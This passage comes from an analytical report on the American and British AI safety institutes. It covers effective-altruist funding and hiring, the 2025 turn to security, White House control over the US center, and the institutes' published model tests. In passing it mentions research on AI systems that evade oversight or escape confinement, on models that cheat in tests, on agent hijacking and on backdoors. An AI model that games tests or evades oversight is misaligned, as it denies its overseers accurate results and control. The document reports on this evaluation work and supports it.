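The Examiner pointed to Buchanan's part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time the two men entered government. Anthropic's later support doesn't show that Moskovitz arranged the policy, and many national security officials wanted the controls for their own reasons. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated the men's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

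Buchanan told the Examiner that he had taken care to obey the law and ethics rules, and that he had reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. The Examiner reported that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500m, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. None of this involved the US institute, but it shows that people from an organisation with Open Philanthropy money held senior White House posts more than a year before Commerce founded the institute.

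### The British institute's founders

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 with public money. That October, Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The taskforce had no regulatory power, but several of its founders and partners came from that network or from organisations close to it.

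The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic. Its first research director, Yarin Gal, was an Oxford computer scientist. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI and had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded. Christiano sat on the advisory board while he still ran the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce's first outside partners included that center's model-testing project and the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

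The advisory board also included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a senior doctor, the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and the deputy national security adviser. The cybersecurity company Trail of Bits was another early partner. People with ties to effective altruism thus played a large part in the technical work, but they shared the advisory board with officials responsible for national security.

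FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that in November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the British Centre for the Governance of AI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain foreign organisations to disclose political work in the United States. He pointed to the centre's comments and testimony on American policy, and to a San Francisco conference it planned to host with the British institute.

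The conference is a direct link between the centre and UK AISI, but it doesn't show that the British government directed the centre's work in Washington. Cruz also described the centre as seemingly focused on "left-wing social policy", an odd description of a group known mainly for research on advanced AI. The centre said it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would answer Cruz.

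### Secrecy and influence

Politico could trace much of the network because its members had published so much about themselves. Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Open Philanthropy published its grants, often naming the officer who had recommended them. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, for example, names the officer behind the $6m grant.

Disclosure was still incomplete. Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the document was unfinished. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying congressional fellows through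 Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where they came from.

The government's own disclosure was worse. Its personnel office couldn't count IPA assignments, and NIST planned research awards without telling the public. This criticism is well supported, whatever the critics think of effective altruism. The government could fix much of the problem by publishing each borrowed official's employer, office and source of salary.

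Influence is harder to prove, but Brendan Bordelon, who reported most of Politico's stories on the network, offered a plausible account of how it might work without instructions from a funder. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy often gave money with few conditions beyond a subject to study, that think tanks found the money hard to refuse, and that people who doubted the focus on extinction became reluctant to criticise it publicly. Such pressure could change which risks officials heard about even if every researcher reported their findings honestly.

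Bordelon had a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work. The recording is some evidence for his claim that the funding troubled people inside RAND. It also shows that they could still object, at least in private.

The funding also did not stop Congress from asking questions. Politico had found Horizon fellows on the staffs of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, though it did not say which party's staff they worked for. Members of the House committee later criticised RAND's research, and the senior Republican on the Senate committee demanded a list of borrowed officials.

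## Does the hiring pattern show capture or a shortage of experts?

The list of borrowed officials that Cruz demanded could show how many people with ties to effective altruism worked at the US institute, but not why the institute took them on. Critics think the movement placed its own people there. The rival explanation is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them learned how at a few companies and nonprofits where effective altruism is common. If so, any government that wants the work done will end up hiring some people with ties to the movement.

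These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Question | If a movement captured the hiring | If experts are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | Many qualified people without ties apply, and managers pass them over | Few qualified people apply, and many of them have ties |
| Who gets the jobs when the government changes? | New managers who dislike the movement find different people | New managers hire from the same companies and nonprofits |
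| What happens when officials exclude people with ties? | Equally able replacements arrive quickly | Posts stay empty or go to people with other skills, or the tests get worse |

The hiring pattern could partly reflect both capture and a shortage of experts. Funders close to effective altruism spent years paying for fellowships and research in AI safety, so they influenced who had experience when governments started hiring. A manager could choose the best candidate every time and still assemble a team that the movement had trained. Critics could reasonably call this indirect capture, but fixing it would require training more people outside the movement rather than replacing the manager.

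### How many people could do the job?

There seems to be no published count of people who can test frontier models. Plenty of people want to work on AI in or near government. Yusuf Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) reports that the US Tech Force, a federal programme for cohorts of 1,000 technologists, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* names fellows chosen from more than 3,700 applicants. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the federation was choosing people to write policy proposals, so neither figure shows how many of these people could find a way around a model's safeguards.

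In a job notice for the US center, NIST says it is recruiting for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". The phrase comes from the legal test for direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip many of the usual hiring steps. According to Mahmood, the federal personnel office has authorised direct hiring for technical AI jobs through 2028. The notice therefore doesn't show that NIST advertised the post and failed to find anyone.

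A lack of money may also limit the center's hiring more than a lack of candidates does. According to its careers page on the NIST website, even the cyber team is not hiring.

The existing staff are a better guide. Mahmood says the center has 20 to 30 full-time employees, most of them computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts who have worked at frontier AI companies, research universities or start-ups. He calls it the government's "densest concentration of AI talent". He was arguing for a larger budget for the center, which gave him a reason to praise its staff, but he works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and had no obvious reason to protect effective altruists. His description suggests that the center hires from a wider pool than a few laboratories and safety nonprofits, though he doesn't say how many employees came from each kind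 of place.

Mahmood also says that most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals, though he gives no figure. US federal agencies can rarely hire people who aren't citizens, so if he is right, their hiring pool is much smaller than the industry's workforce.

Information about the British staff is less complete. Jade Leung, one of UK AISI's leaders, came from OpenAI. An interim director appointed in September 2025 had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to Transformer. We can't infer from these two careers where the rest of the technical staff worked before.

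### Pay, shares and recommendations

In December 2025 NIST advertised a technical job at the center with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200, the ceiling for ordinary federal salaries. Mahmood says the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, citing Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. The top NIST salary is less than 40% of that. Bonuses at NIST can raise total pay to $250,600, and the personnel office can allow more for posts it considers critical.

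The complaint about pay and slow hiring crosses political lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also says that federal rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit and keep top technical staff.

Stock holdings are another obstacle to hiring. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) explains that many AI experts hold stock options or other financial stakes in their employers that could create conflicts of interest in government service. Selling them for a short posting is unattractive, and restrictions after leaving government could interfere with a later job.

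Nonprofit researchers usually have no such shares to sell, and they give up less salary. Rules that protect the government from corporate influence may therefore tilt recruitment toward nonprofits, including those that effective-altruist funders support. Low pay may also tilt recruitment, because someone who gives up $300,000 a year to test models for the government probably cares a lot about the work. Fear of an AI catastrophe is one reason to care, along with patriotism and curiosity. People who fear a catastrophe could then make up a larger share of applicants than of the whole field, even if no manager preferred them.

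The way managers find candidates could strengthen the pattern. According to the Institute for Law & AI, hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and judge specialists quickly. These managers will probably ask a few experts for names, and experts tend to recommend people they know. This would be hard to distinguish from a movement placing its members. To some extent it would be the same thing, since people outside the network would never be fairly considered.

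Direct hiring eases the shortage of experts but makes suspicion of capture harder to dispel. Mahmood notes that the government designed its slow ranking and selection rules to combat favouritism. An agency that skips them can hire an expert before a company does, but it may have no ranked list of candidates to show critics.

### Why a raw count cannot settle it

Suppose a hypothetical institute has ten technical employees, four of whom have links to effective altruism. Whether four is surprising depends on the base rate, the share of all qualified candidates who have such links.

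If managers ignore the links and draw each employee independently from a large pool with base rate *p*, the probability that exactly *k* of the ten have links is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from ten. The probability that at least four have links is the sum of these probabilities for *k* from four to ten.

| Invented base rate | Average number with links in a team of ten | Chance of four or more | Chance of six or more |
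|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 3 | 35% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 6 | 95% | 63% |

At a base rate of 10%, only about one team in 78 would include four or more linked people by chance, so the reporter would have good reason to investigate. At a base rate of 30%, about one team in three would. At 60%, four would be below average, and the reporter might wonder whether managers had avoided people with links.

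Favouritism can also produce nearly the same share of linked staff as a neutral process, so counting staff may not show which one an institute used. Suppose 10% of candidates have links and managers are four times as likely to hire one of them as an equally qualified person without links. Linked people will then get about 31% of the jobs (0.4 ÷ 1.3). If managers have no preference but 30% of candidates have links, linked people will get 30%.

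Former colleagues follow each other into jobs, so large clusters appear more often than the table suggests. Reporters also choose which offices to write about. Even if every manager hired fairly, a search of 78 teams of ten, drawn from a pool where 10% of people are linked, would find on average about one team with four or more linked people.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a link. A strict definition might require a grant or a job from an effective-altruist organisation, while a loose one might include everyone who has worked at Anthropic, because Moskovitz invested in it. Either can be useful if the critic applies it to both the staff and the whole hiring pool. Applying the loose definition to the staff and the strict one to everyone else would make almost any team look captured.

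There seems to be no full count of staff with links at either institute and no estimate of the base rate, so critics have neither number.

### Burns, Fall and the vacant post

A 2026 appointment by the Trump administration partly tests these two explanations. The administration disliked the institute's earlier agenda and had no wish to reward effective altruists, but its Commerce Department still chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. The White House had him removed within days.

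Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that he was already director when officials asked him to resign, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press also reports that the government hired and then fired him. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a story for the conservative Daily Signal, wrote that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. According to a note under her story, an earlier version had Burns leaving the center. The accounts may describe the same few days, since a new director can hold the title before completing onboarding.

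Burns's selection fits the shortage explanation. Officials who had good reason to look elsewhere still chose a researcher who had worked at two of the companies whose models the center tests. A critic could reply that the network was strong enough to influence hiring even in Lutnick's department. The public record doesn't settle the question because it doesn't show who recommended Burns or whom else the department considered.

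Burns's removal is weaker evidence about effective altruism than it may seem. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Mitchell and MeriTalk both mention Burns's connection to Anthropic, but neither mentions his beliefs. The White House seems to have excluded him because of a quarrel with his former employer, and it left Christiano in place.

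The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run large scientific organisations but had not built his career at a frontier AI company. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Fall directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served as acting head of its advanced research agency, and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research.

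Fall resigned in July. The administration gave no reason, though a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership but mentioned no time limit.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who took over NIST on 30 June, also became the center's acting director. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

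Raman may not have full control. CNA, citing The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

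If experts are scarce, we would expect a long vacancy when officials exclude people from the leading laboratories. But the administration has given candidates other reasons to stay away. One director lasted four days, and the next would have to share authority with the White House. Directors and testers also need different skills. Fall's career shows that the government can find experienced scientists to manage the center, but this is weak evidence that it could replace the people who design the tests.

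On the available evidence, a shortage of experts explains the hiring better than deliberate placement does. That judgment rests mainly on the low pay, the obstacles for people who own shares, and the choice of Burns, and it could change if NIST released its applicant records. Dismissing technical staff with ties to effective altruism and comparing the center's tests before and after would be a much better experiment, but nobody seems to have tried it.

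### Remedies for both worries

Higher pay would help whether the cause is capture or a shortage of experts. It would attract people who like the work but aren't willing to lose more than half their income to do it, and the center would depend less on people driven by fear of catastrophe. Mahmood proposes giving the center an annual budget of $50m to $100m and letting each government agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range. Critics who worry about a small, like-minded staff have good reason to support both proposals.

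Some of his other proposals would widen the pool of experts but could create conflicts of interest. He suggests a reserve of technologists who could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. If the center used them to test models, they would be judging their employers' products or those of competitors. He also wants agencies to make more use of IPA assignments, the arrangement that Cruz investigated. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center itself has invited experts to join through guest-researcher posts and nonprofit collaborations, so the Trump administration still needs people whom someone else may be paying.

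Disclosure should therefore cover everyone who helps design or run a test, not just borrowed officials, and should include past research grants and fellowships. The center shouldn't ask about philosophical beliefs, because such questions would be intrusive and easy to answer falsely. Auditors could supply the missing base rate by reporting, without names, how many applicants were qualified, how many had taken money from a given set of funders, and how many from each group were hired.

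A Senate bill could lead to such an audit. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and require reports and audits by the Government Accountability Office and an inspector general. It would also set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the federal government. But research security usually means protection against foreign governments, so those rules might do nothing about a domestic donor.

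Recusal works well for financial ties. Burns could have stayed out of tests of Anthropic's models while supervising tests of other companies' models, although a director who can't oversee work on a leading developer is of limited use. The problem grows in a team of 20 to 30, where several people may have worked for the same company. The center could instead let former employees explain how a system works and leave the scoring to colleagues with no stake in it.

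Mixed teams can help counter biased beliefs if the members disagree about the danger and settle the rules together before testing begins. A biologist who doubts that chatbots help terrorists and an alignment researcher who fears that they do could agree on the questions, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. Neither could then keep testing until the result matched their expectations. Hiring people from different careers wouldn't achieve this if one of them still made all the decisions.

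Outsiders also need to see the method. NDTV notes that the center has revealed little about how it evaluates language models. The center could publish its scoring rules, time limits and numbers of attempts. Publishing some tests in full would be unwise, because questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. The center could give the complete materials for those tests to reviewers with security clearances.

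Those reviewers could repeat a sample of the tests. UK AISI is the obvious partner because it has the skills and often the access, but the two bodies share research, and Mahmood says their agreement covers staff exchanges. If they share a blind spot, a matching result from UK AISI won't expose it. A university or commercial laboratory with no effective-altruist funding would be a better check on ideological bias, provided it didn't depend on income from the company whose model it was testing.

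## What did the 2025 turn to security and competitiveness change?

The Trump administration rewrote the US institute's instructions and changed its name, but didn't try to balance its staff or check its results for bias. Officials in Washington and London began to talk less about safety and more about security and economic growth, but most of the testing went on as before.

### Vance in Paris and Kyle in Munich

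In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that such conferences were often too risk-averse and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for rejecting European-style precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", or letting people try new technologies without first asking the government.

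Vance also talked about security. In a passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused foreign adversaries of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and promised that the administration would block these efforts. To do that, somebody in government has to examine foreign models, so a testing body could still be useful to an administration that disliked talk of safety.

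Later that week Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name reflects a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it listed bias, misinformation and humans losing control of AI among the risks to study.

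Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. This claim of continuity isn't quite right about bias, but it is right about loss of control. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republished, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with both.

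Britain therefore dropped the subject that matters most to people worried about present-day discrimination and kept the one effective altruists are known for. The renaming strengthened the movement's influence, contrary to any hope of purging it.

### The American mandates compared

The new American mandate is a list of six tasks in the US Department of Commerce statement that Lutnick issued on 3 June 2025. The old mandate was spread across the department's founding announcement in November 2023, Biden's executive order, and the work the institute took on during 2024.

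| Subject | US institute, 2023–2024 | US center, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Unclassified tests that focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Mostly kept |
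| Guidance | Guidelines and standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines for security and help with voluntary standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| Other agencies | A joint taskforce on national security testing, called TRAINS | Joint methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence officials | Kept |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing where content came from | Nothing | Dropped |
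| Foreign models | Nothing in the founding announcement | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence, and comparisons of American and adversary systems | Added |
| Work abroad | Leadership of an international network of safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments | New purpose |

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows about it take control of a system or make it misbehave.

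For critics who thought the old institute chased speculative dangers, the key word is "demonstrable", which suggests that testers should look for dangers they can show in an experiment. But Lutnick didn't define it, and a laboratory test can show that a model will help with a weapon without showing that anyone would succeed in building one. Different testers could therefore read the word as excluding a great deal or almost nothing.

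Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised both to free innovators from national security standards and to keep their systems secure by those standards. The two promises are compatible if the standards are voluntary, as the third row of the table suggests.

The change that mattered most to companies was Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement to report safety tests. As a result, developers were already dealing with the institute entirely by choice when Lutnick renamed it.

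### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online collection of AI laws and policies, mentions the center in more than a dozen recommendations. They include:

- leading tests of American frontier models, with their developers, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
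- checking whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers;
- looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, especially in critical infrastructure;
- working with the military research agency DARPA on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), on ways to control AI systems, and on resistance to attack;
- helping to protect AI companies from hackers and disloyal insiders;
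- helping to write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work;
- helping other agencies to test the AI they use, and hosting meetings on testing at least twice a year.

Within seven weeks, the plan added back radiological and nuclear weapons, which Lutnick had left off his list of examples. It justified testing American models on the grounds that they are ahead, so their dangers probably show what adversaries will soon have.

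The most surprising recommendation in the Trump administration's plan is the one on interpretability and control. The plan justified it by military need, on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use where lives are at stake. Researchers who fear losing control of AI want the same work, and they got it into the plan even though the plan doesn't mention that fear.

People with quite different politics liked the AI Action Plan's section on frontier risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put it first among the recommendations that excited him. The R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech, also approved, writing in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* that the plan "appropriately emphasizes" the importance of federal evaluation.

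However, the plan set no budget for the center. More than a dozen assignments are a lot for such a small staff, and the center shared several of them with much larger departments that could do the work with little help from it.

### Why Lutnick kept the institute

Lutnick doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he redirected the institute rather than closing it. The administration could easily have closed it, since no statute required it to exist and the order that had given it much of its work was no longer in force.

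His statement and the Action Plan suggest two reasons. The administration wanted to know what Chinese models could do and whether they were safe to use. That requires testers, who need results from American models for comparison. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the center later published an evaluation of a model from China's DeepSeek. The administration also wanted to help American companies. Lutnick made the center their main government contact for testing and told it to argue their case against foreign regulators. Keeping the center also cost little, at about $10m a year.

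This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that government testing of frontier models is unnecessary. Lutnick shared the critics' complaints about the institute and could have closed it, but he still wanted the tests. It's weaker evidence that the institute has to be the one to run them. Governments often keep an office because closing it is too much trouble, and giving an office more tasks without more money is a weak endorsement.

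### A real correction or a new name?

Critics can make a good case that they won. The government stopped requiring safety reports, the center's task list no longer includes work on AI-generated content, and American officials now have instructions to fight foreign regulation rather than build a network of safety institutes. The center also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, although it didn't say in its announcement which terms had changed.

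The case for seeing the change as mostly one of name is that the testers continued their earlier work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published that September, says that CAISI had helped American developers with security "for the last year". CAISI was less than four months old, so NIST was counting work that had begun under Biden. The American testers were also still working with UK AISI. According to Axios, CAISI was expected to pivot from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing models.

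Both readings are partly right. A developer that submitted a model for testing in late 2025 would have noticed little difference from a year earlier, but a European regulator would have noticed a lot. Critics who objected to compulsory reporting or to work on social harms saw policy move substantially their way. Those who thought the government had no business testing private companies' models for catastrophic risks did not, and the Action Plan committed the administration to more of that testing.

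### The May 2026 agreements and the June halt

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover research as well as testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed over 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. It adds that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce, which the Trump administration had kept.

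Axios seems to have exaggerated in calling the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, since Lutnick had told the center to seek such agreements eleven months before. The bigger news was a report one day earlier that the administration was considering government clearance of new models.

The White House soon had the announcement taken down. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials wanted it removed while they finished the June 2026 executive order, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story doesn't say that the agreements ended.

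Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The center kept testing models for the government's own use. The July report on Kimi K3 fits the Action Plan, which recommended publishing evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate but included no such recommendation for American models.

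The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security concerns to carry more weight. Other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A national security memo published around the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the center.

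Innovation-side arguments differed. OpenAI asked for a stronger center, with more money and responsibilities, while David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who ran it. His warning is relevant to critics of the center, because weakening the center wouldn't necessarily reduce testing and could leave intelligence officials to do it in secret.

### The move toward the White House

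Pressure on the administration grew over the summer as AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading technology companies. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord, in which the companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and ensure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Vance had declined to talk about AI safety nineteen months earlier, but the administration was now asking companies to guard against AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

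The accord relies on company staff, outside auditors and board committees, and its four commitments don't mention the center. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report on a later meeting between officials and the companies, says the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and have the committees meet by 31 January 2027.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is his deputy. Later that month, a report emerged that the White House planned to take three of the center's senior officials. According to CNA, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

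Lutnick still has some role. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that he discussed testing before release with Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a White House meeting of the Force in November. Some members of Congress want to give security agencies more of the work than the White House does. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November by one Democrat and one Republican, that would have the National Security Agency review models.

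### Who influences the center now?

The Associated Press' November story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives both sides of the argument over the center's informal ties to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump.

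The optimists can point to UK AISI's close ties to the prime minister, but UK AISI also publishes a lot of its work and has a much bigger budget than the American center. The American center has moved closer to the president while publishing less, and the hoped-for increase in its funding has not yet come.

There is also a democratic argument for White House control, since voters can remove a president but not a philanthropist or a network of researchers. Critics who believe that an unelected movement captured the institute might reasonably prefer to have the president's staff in charge. I think White House control works well for deciding which risks the center should study, because elected leaders are supposed to set priorities, but badly for deciding which results the public may see. An official who can hold back an embarrassing result has a kind of influence over the institute that no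 funder of effective altruism is known to have had.

The turn to security changed the source of outside influence over the center and probably increased that influence. The evidence of direct political interference in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that effective altruists steered the institute before 2025. White House officials removed a director within days, had an announcement taken down and stopped reports from coming out. However, the accounts of the June halt come from unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding.

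Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and it will soon be better placed to get an answer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. The chairs will have political motives of their own, but if they obtain the unpublished assessments and any White House comments on the drafts, they could establish whether officials altered the center's findings or only withheld them.

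## Do the institutes' tests follow effective-altruist priorities?

If effective altruists had captured the institutes, their influence should be visible in what the institutes test. The American body's published work shows little sign of it, before or after the 2025 change of mandate. UK AISI does much more of the research that effective altruists care about most, although that research has been within its mandate from the start.

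### What the institutes have published

The table below sorts the main published work by subject. The American entries come mostly from NIST's news lists. The British ones come from the 41 posts that UK AISI published on its website between January and 26 October 2026.

| Subject | US institute, to May 2025 | US center, since June 2025 | UK AISI, January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Part of the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Attacks on ChatGPT Agent; research on agent hijacking | 7 posts |
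| Biological and chemical | Part of both joint tests | A section of the report on GLM-5.2 | 2 posts |
| Loss of human control | AI development tasks in both joint tests, a borderline case | No report mainly on this subject | 8 posts |
| Societal harms | Work on showing where AI-generated content came from | Nothing outside the reports on Chinese models | 5 posts |
| Foreign models | None | Reports on DeepSeek (two), Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | 2 posts |
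| Testing methods | Two drafts of guidance on misuse | Papers on statistics and on monitoring AI after release | 11 posts |

Each British post counts once, under its main subject, so a post mainly about Chinese models counts under foreign models even if it concerns hacking. The count excludes six posts that announce partnerships or grants or set out general views. "Loss of human control" covers AI systems that act against instructions, evade oversight or escape confinement, and research on preventing this. The American output is too small and varied for a count to mean much, so the table lists the main items instead. An American report can appear in several rows.

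This method gives a short note the same weight as a year's research, and some posts could go in another row. For example, two British posts listed under testing methods deal with models that cheat in tests and with what an agent can find out about its testers. Moving both to loss of control would raise that subject's share from 23% to 29%.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a handful of reports. The unpublished evaluations could include plenty of work on loss of control, and outsiders can't check. UK AISI also withheld its biology results from the o1 test, so its public list may understate its work on weapons.

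### The joint test of o1

In late 2024 the two institutes separately tested a version of o1 before its public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In most tests, software gave the model a task and some tools. It then ran each of the model's commands in a sealed environment and showed the model the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps. This version was bad at using tools, so the testers first practised on other tasks and fixed the faults they could.

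To test hacking skills, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional competitions in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each puzzle, o1 solved 18 and the best of four comparison models solved 14. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes to solve.

UK AISI used 47 puzzles, 32 of which it had written privately, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. On puzzles that experts judged suitable for a technical person with no security background, o1 solved 79% and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the next level, for someone with one to three years of security experience, Claude solved 46% and o1 solved 36%, although the summary lists 46% for o1 as well.

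The US institute tested o1's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did worse than PhD-level scientists on four of the five groups of questions and about as well on the fifth, which was about reading tables in papers. When the testers rewrote some questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, its scores generally fell, probably because it had reached some of its earlier answers by eliminating the other options.

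The last part tested whether o1 could do the work of an AI developer. The US institute gave it nine machine-learning tasks and scored it from 0% (a simple starting point) to 100% (the best known human result). o1 averaged 48%, about the same as the best comparison model. On UK AISI's machine-learning tasks, o1 succeeded 2% of the time.

The institutes' results for o1 don't look biased toward catastrophe, though people worried about catastrophe may have influenced which subjects the institutes tested. o1 beat the other models on one set of hacking puzzles, trailed Claude on another, and mostly fell short of human biologists. The institutes also warned readers not to take the results as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release.

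### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

By 2026 the US center was publishing a different kind of report. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the center needed no agreement with the company to test it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

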